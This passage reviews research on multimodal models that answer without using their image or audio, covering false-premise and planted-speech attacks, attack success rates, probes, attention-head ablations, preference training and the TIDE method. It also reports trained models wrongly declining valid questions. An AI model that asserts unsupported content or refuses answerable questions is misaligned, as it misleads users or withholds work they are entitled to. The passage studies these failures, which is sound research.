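Small samples are common in this field. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, the estimated harm from swapped hints comes from 48 pairs of pictures and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 10 points. In DO-Bench, the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on cropped objects is three answers out of 248. AHA-Eval is larger, and if its items divide evenly among the eight conditions, each rate comes from about 800 items and has a margin of error of up to 3.5 points. But the paper's text and table disagree. For Audio Flamingo 3 on explicit queries with planted speech, the text gives rates of 53.40% for random sounds and 67.05% for plausible ones, while the table gives 58.50% and 58.24%. The gap between random and plausible sounds is therefore about 14 points in the text and 0.3 points in the table.

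Changes in wording can alter rankings. On DO-Bench's resistance score, InternVL2.5-8B beat the largest Qwen2.5-VL model by four points with the first of three sets of phrasings for the user's claim and lost to it by 11 with the second. Rewriting the question can have larger effects. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on new ones written directly from the same images. The paper warns that the new questions may simply be harder.

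Leaked items, which appeared in a model's training data, affect each score differently. In a blind test, a memorized answer raises the score without the image and narrows the gap between that score and the score with the image, even if the model would use the image for a new question. In an attack suite where the right response is always to reject the premise, leaked items can train a model to reject every premise, including true ones, which lowers its attack success rate. Positive controls would detect this, as well as false abstention after deliberate training.

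Swapping inputs gives some protection against memorisation, because a model is unlikely to have seen the new combination before. Elazar and colleagues found that adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy on MultiNLI, but the share of swaps that changed its answer fell from 93% to 62%. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the dataset, although this alone wouldn't explain why the examples made such a difference. Selch and colleagues chose papers from 2024 and 2025 to limit leakage, but the papers and their reviews are public, so that protection weakens with each new generation of models.

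## Why models answer without their inputs, and training against it

Ordinary training does little to make a multimodal model use a picture when the question already suggests the answer. Ahmed and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical argument and a training method. Other researchers have looked for the cause inside models or trained models on attack items to see whether the failures go away.

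### How little a model loses by ignoring the image

Each training example has an image, a question and the correct answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Ahmed and colleagues compare two ideal models. One uses the question Q and the image V, and its average loss is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains when both are known. The other uses only the question, and its average loss is H(A|Q). The difference is I(A;V|Q), the information the image adds about the answer.

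If a model is asked the color of 100 bananas, 90 yellow and ten green, ignoring the image adds 0.47 bits per question to its loss. With 99 yellow and one green, it adds only 0.08 bits. If most training questions are this easy to answer without the image, a model that uses the image will have only a slightly lower loss than one that ignores it.

This doesn't prove that training produces a model that ignores images. As long as the image adds any information, the grounded model still has the lowest loss, and enough training should in principle find it. The argument therefore has to explain why training stops before that point. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the language model, already trained on text, can predict most answers from the start, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from. Consistent with this, researchers at Meta and Oxford found that longer text-only training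 reduces later attention to images.

If the argument is right, models should also answer without an image most often where the image improves accuracy least. Ahmed and colleagues checked this with five models on ten sets of questions. Images raised accuracy by 77 points on scanned documents but by only one point on a set of medical exam questions. Across the 50 combinations of model and question set, models answered without the image less often when the image raised accuracy more (a correlation of −0.41). But the correlation was close to zero when multiple-choice questions (−0.07) and open-ended ones (−0.05) were considered separately, so it mostly reflects the difference between the two formats.

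### What the training data leave out

If every training question comes with its own picture, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a blank or mismatched one. Declining is never the correct answer in training, so the model has no chance to learn it.

Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv.$$

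Here ∅ is the missing image, and $\hat p(v\mid q)$ is how likely image v is to accompany question q in the training data. For "What colour is the banana?", the average gives "yellow". If models average this way, Gemini 3 Pro's invented diseases reflect the medical images in its training data. The averaging is an assumption, and a model could reach the same answers in other ways.

Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with their correct pictures only, then tested it with black pictures and wrong ones. Its mirage rate, the share of replies that treat either kind as the right picture, rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. This is some evidence that ordinary training causes the problem, but much of the rise may come from learning a terse style that leaves no room for objections. The training answers were typically about three tokens long, and telling the original model to answer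 directly raised its rate to 89.9%.

### Attention, confidence and probes

Seth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni attends less to the audio on implicit queries than on explicit ones. But this comparison is between types of query, not between right and wrong answers. The two types also need different replies, and a reply about how far away a seagull is may use the audio less for that reason alone.

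Seth and colleagues also measured how confident the model was when it wrongly answered "yes". They report high confidence for 76.3% of plausible absent sounds and 23.7% of random ones. The first figure can't be a share of all plausible absent sounds, because the model accepted only 28% of them on explicit queries. The two figures add up to 100%, so they may be each type's share of the confident errors.

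Direct comparisons of right and wrong answers give less support to the attention explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. In the layers where attention to the image peaks, the model attended to the image about equally whether the object it named was real or invented. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found no meaningful difference in a model that refines its whole reply over several passes.

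Wang and colleagues found a difference between real and invented objects when they converted the model's internal vectors for the attended regions into words. For a real suitcase they got fragments such as "suit" and "lug", but for an invented phone the words didn't match. They then masked the regions and asked for a new description. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared from it, which suggests the model had misread something ambiguous, such as a dark blur as a phone. The other third remained and the attention moved elsewhere, as it would if the model were relying on its prior.

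In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, to recognise answers that a model gave with the image present but did not base on it. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model instead said that it needed the image. To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the wording alone changed the label.

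Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. Probes on the main stream of activity through the network were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 45% to 67% for a classifier that used only the words of the reply. The probes' advantage was clearest on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, where they scored 75% and 72% on the two models and the word classifier scored 62% and 59%.

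Probes on the difference between the activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. But the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so these probes may partly detect the comparison that defined the labels.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes: the model either answers from patterns in the text, or forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They think the second is more common on VQA-RAD, where the text helps little and the probes worked best. Separating the two causes should have made each easier to detect, but accuracy did not improve when they trained separate probes for questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't.

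Attention and probe results are correlational, so they may reflect a by-product of the mirage instead of its cause. The probes' labels are also uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it had one. To establish a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the model's internal activity

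*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment using pictures in which a model had already counted the objects correctly. The researchers then asked the model to describe the objects, but overstated their number in the prompt, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. Three models repeated the false number 43% to 64% of the time.

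The researchers then disabled between three and ten attention heads in each model by replacing each head's output with its average. The models repeated the false number 1% to 10% of the time and gave the true number 71% to 78% of the time, compared with 31% to 46% before. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. With the original heads disabled, the models still counted about as well as before when asked directly, and they also copied false colours less often.

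This is strong evidence that deference to the question causes these errors, because the models could already count the flowers. The two models built on the same language model, Qwen2, shared half of their ten most influential heads despite having different image encoders, so the fault seems to lie mainly in the language model.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five models directly about objects that were absent from the image. They added heavy noise to the image vectors, then restored one component of the network at a time to see how much it affected the answer. Weakening the components most associated with false "yes" answers cut hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The same change reduced errors about relations between objects but not errors about attributes such as colour,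 so a single repair is unlikely to fix every kind of hallucination.

Allouche and Keshet instead tried to increase the model's use of its input. Their method, LIME, estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the next word, then adjusts the model's internal vectors so that the image or sound contributes more. On Audio Hallucination QA, it raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.2% to 63.4% for random sounds and from 50.1% to 53.1% for plausible ones.

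However, the attack success rate probably rose. Half of that benchmark's questions are about sounds that are present, so the published accuracy and F1 scores can be used to estimate how often the model answered "yes" for present and for absent sounds. With plausible sounds, Allouche and Keshet's method would have raised the rate of "yes" answers from about 13% to 28% for present sounds, and from about 12% to 21% for absent ones. The model got slightly better at distinguishing the two, even though more attacks succeeded.

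### Preference training on audio attacks

Seth and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-Omni. One was adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, and the other was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They built the 120,000 training pairs, called AHA-Guard, by applying the method that produced AHA-Eval to separate recordings from the same collections. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

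| Attack | Original model | Step-by-step prompt | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sound, explicit | 23.58 | 13.56 | 13.88 |
| Random sound, implicit | 68.74 | 82.90 | 39.01 |
| Plausible sound, explicit | 28.32 | 21.59 | 33.16 |
| Plausible sound, implicit | 79.19 | 86.87 | 40.24 |
| Planted speech, random, explicit | 68.87 | 79.38 | 68.94 |
| Planted speech, random, implicit | 59.59 | 72.16 | 40.62 |
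| Planted speech, plausible, explicit | 94.57 | 94.19 | 67.84 |
| Planted speech, plausible, implicit | 96.71 | 97.29 | 86.63 |

The prompt helped when the model was asked whether a sound existed, but it made every kind of implicit query more successful as an attack. A model can reason step by step about how far away the seagulls are, starting from the premise that they exist, without checking whether there are any.

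Preference training worked best on implicit queries without planted speech. For plausible sounds, the rate at which the model accepted these queries' false premises fell from 79.19% to 40.24%. This is the paper's headline reduction of "up to 49%", which is relative; the absolute fall is 39 percentage points. The trained model also became worse at explicit queries about plausible sounds, and no better at describing recordings in which a voice mentions a random sound.

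Seth and colleagues included questions about sounds that are present, to keep the model from learning to deny everything. The rejected replies to these questions omit real sounds or add false ones. They conclude that the training caused no bias towards rejection, but they publish no results for present sounds. The higher rate on plausible explicit queries is some evidence for their conclusion, since a model that had learned to deny sounds would have done better there. But the training could also have made the model more likely to say "yes" to sounds that fit the scene.

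### The same approach with images

Khayatan and colleagues used a similar method on two image models and did publish positive controls. They trained on 20,000 preference pairs built from generated pictures, giving more weight to pairs whose two replies differed clearly. On HalluScope, the share of false premises that the models rejected rose from 6% to 85% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 58% to 83% for Qwen2-VL. But LLaVA-1.5 recognised fewer of the objects that were present, 84% compared with 95%.

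CP-Bench, a benchmark from another group, has questions with both false and true premises. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | False premise, before | False premise, after | True premise, before | True premise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5 | 73.5 | 100 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 69.6 |

After training, both models were much better at telling true premises from false ones, but they wrongly challenged more than a quarter of the true ones. If a model decided whether to object without using the picture, its scores on true and false premises would add up to about 100%. The sum rose from 101% to 146% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 107% to 145% for Qwen2-VL, so the models had not simply learned to object more often.

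The improvement depended on the kind of training question. Khayatan and colleagues removed one type of pair at a time, keeping the total number constant, and found that this mainly hurt results on benchmarks with similarly structured questions. But results fell on every benchmark when they removed the pairs in which both replies accept a real object and the rejected one gets its attributes wrong. This may be because learning when to object doesn't help the model choose between these replies, so it has to use the details of the picture.

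### TIDE

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, follows from the two halves of their argument. Its first stage trains the connector between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own picture from among five candidates. The second stage trains small additions to the language model, using four versions of each question:

- with the correct picture, where the target is the correct answer;
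- with a black picture, where the target is a statement that the picture is blank;
- with a wrong picture from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray;
- with a wrong picture from a different domain.

For both kinds of wrong picture, the model is trained to reply that the picture doesn't show what the question asks about. The training set has 12,000 examples built from 3,000 questions.

Ahmed and colleagues applied this recipe to ten open models, repeating some with different random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. On 1,000 new questions, the original models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong pictures. After training, the rates were 2.9% to 18.1%. A GPT-5.5 judge with descriptions of the pictures decided which answers were mirages. It overestimated mirages in a check against human labels, so the true rates are probably lower.

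For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds, the rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black pictures and from 23.7% to 3.5% on pictures from another domain. It fell least, from 37.5% to 24.4%, on wrong pictures from the same domain, which is the most realistic medical case because a misfiled scan is an error of this kind.

Training against mirages also causes false abstention, in which a model fails to answer a valid question. Across the four seeds, the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to answer on 3.5% to 25.0% of valid pictures, compared with 2.6% for the original model. The seeds with the fewest mirages declined valid questions most often. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that failed to answer 44.3% of valid questions and whose accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust this balance after training. Making one Qwen run less likely to begin a refusal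 cut its false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its mirage rate from about 6% to 10.3%.

### The theorem and the training that worked

Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem about the first stage, but it covers a different loss from the one they used. The theorem's loss compares how much each candidate image raises the probability of the correct answer. With K candidates, a model that ignores the image treats them all alike and has a loss of log K, while a grounded model can achieve a lower loss.

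The theorem is weaker than it first appears. It states that if the image adds information, no model that ignores the image minimises the combined loss, but this is already true of the ordinary loss. Its first part also implies that a grounded model can beat log K by at most I(A;V|Q), which is small when the answer can be predicted largely from the question alone. In that case the new loss, like the ordinary one, hardly separates a grounded model from one that ignores the image.

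In practice, the first stage compares the vectors for the question and the image without using the answer. Ahmed and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover this version. In an earlier experiment, they trained a model with the theorem's loss, and its mirage rate stayed close to the original model's. They explain that the term for the missing image cancels out of that loss, so the training can't affect what the model does without an image.

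On its own, the first stage as implemented raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In a smaller test, the second stage alone gave a mirage rate of 6.1% and a false abstention rate of 22.2%, while one run of both stages gave 6.0% and 29.2%. So for this model, nearly all the benefit seems to come from examples of when to decline, which supports the argument about missing training data more than the one about the loss.

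### Blocking answers instead of retraining

A separate program can also check whether a picture is relevant to the question before releasing the model's answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and Haque, 2026) tested such a detector on 14 models with mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. The detector cut the rate to 7.5%, though it was only 83.5% accurate at classifying inputs as related, unrelated or blank.

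Ahmed and colleagues compared their training method, TIDE, with a detector based on SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both reached a 6.0% mirage rate, and the detector had slightly fewer false abstentions (25.8% compared with 29.2%). The model trained with TIDE gave more correct answers on valid pictures (45.4% compared with 38.4%), since training can change a model's answers as well as make it abstain, while a detector can only discard them.

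### Better grounding or a learned template

Training on attack items lowers the attack success rate, but the model may only have learned to recognise the attack. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments with different training examples help show whether it has. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the second stage alone. The first three columns of figures are mirage rates.

| Training examples | Black picture | Wrong picture, same domain | Wrong picture, other domain | False abstention |
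|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct pictures only | 100 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Correct and black | 0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0 |
| Correct and wrong, same domain | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Correct and wrong, other domain | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| All four versions | 0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Correct pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

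Training with black pictures taught the model to recognise black pictures and almost nothing else. A tester who used only that attack would have reported that the problem was completely fixed. Training with wrong pictures from the same domain carried over much better to other attacks, because the model had to compare the picture with the question. Training with unanswerable questions about correct pictures, using the same refusal wording, left the overall mirage rate at 77.3%. The model therefore needs training examples in which the picture is the reason to decline.

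Training on all four versions does generalize to new subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues left out each of the ten domains in turn, the mirage rate on the missing domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full recipe trained on all ten. On MMStar, a benchmark from outside the training data, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. However, the MMStar test used the same types of attack as the training, blank and wrong pictures, with new questions and images.

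Training against one type of attack did little to protect against another. On HallusionBench, where the picture belongs to the question but has often been edited, TIDE scored 56.7% and the original model 56.2%, a difference well within sampling error. In the other direction, training on an older dataset that teaches models to reject false premises about valid pictures still left the mirage rate at 73.9%. TIDE thus seems to teach a model to check whether it has a suitable picture, which is a real form of dependence on the input, but not to read the picture more accurately.

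AHA-Guard has had no comparable test. The same pipeline produced its training pairs and the AHA-Eval questions, so a model could score better by learning how Gemini phrases a false premise or which absent sounds Gemini tends to choose. A stronger test would use questions written by people about new recordings, and would pair each question about an absent sound with one about a sound that is present. It would also include an attack that the training data doesn't cover, such as replacing the recording while keeping the question.
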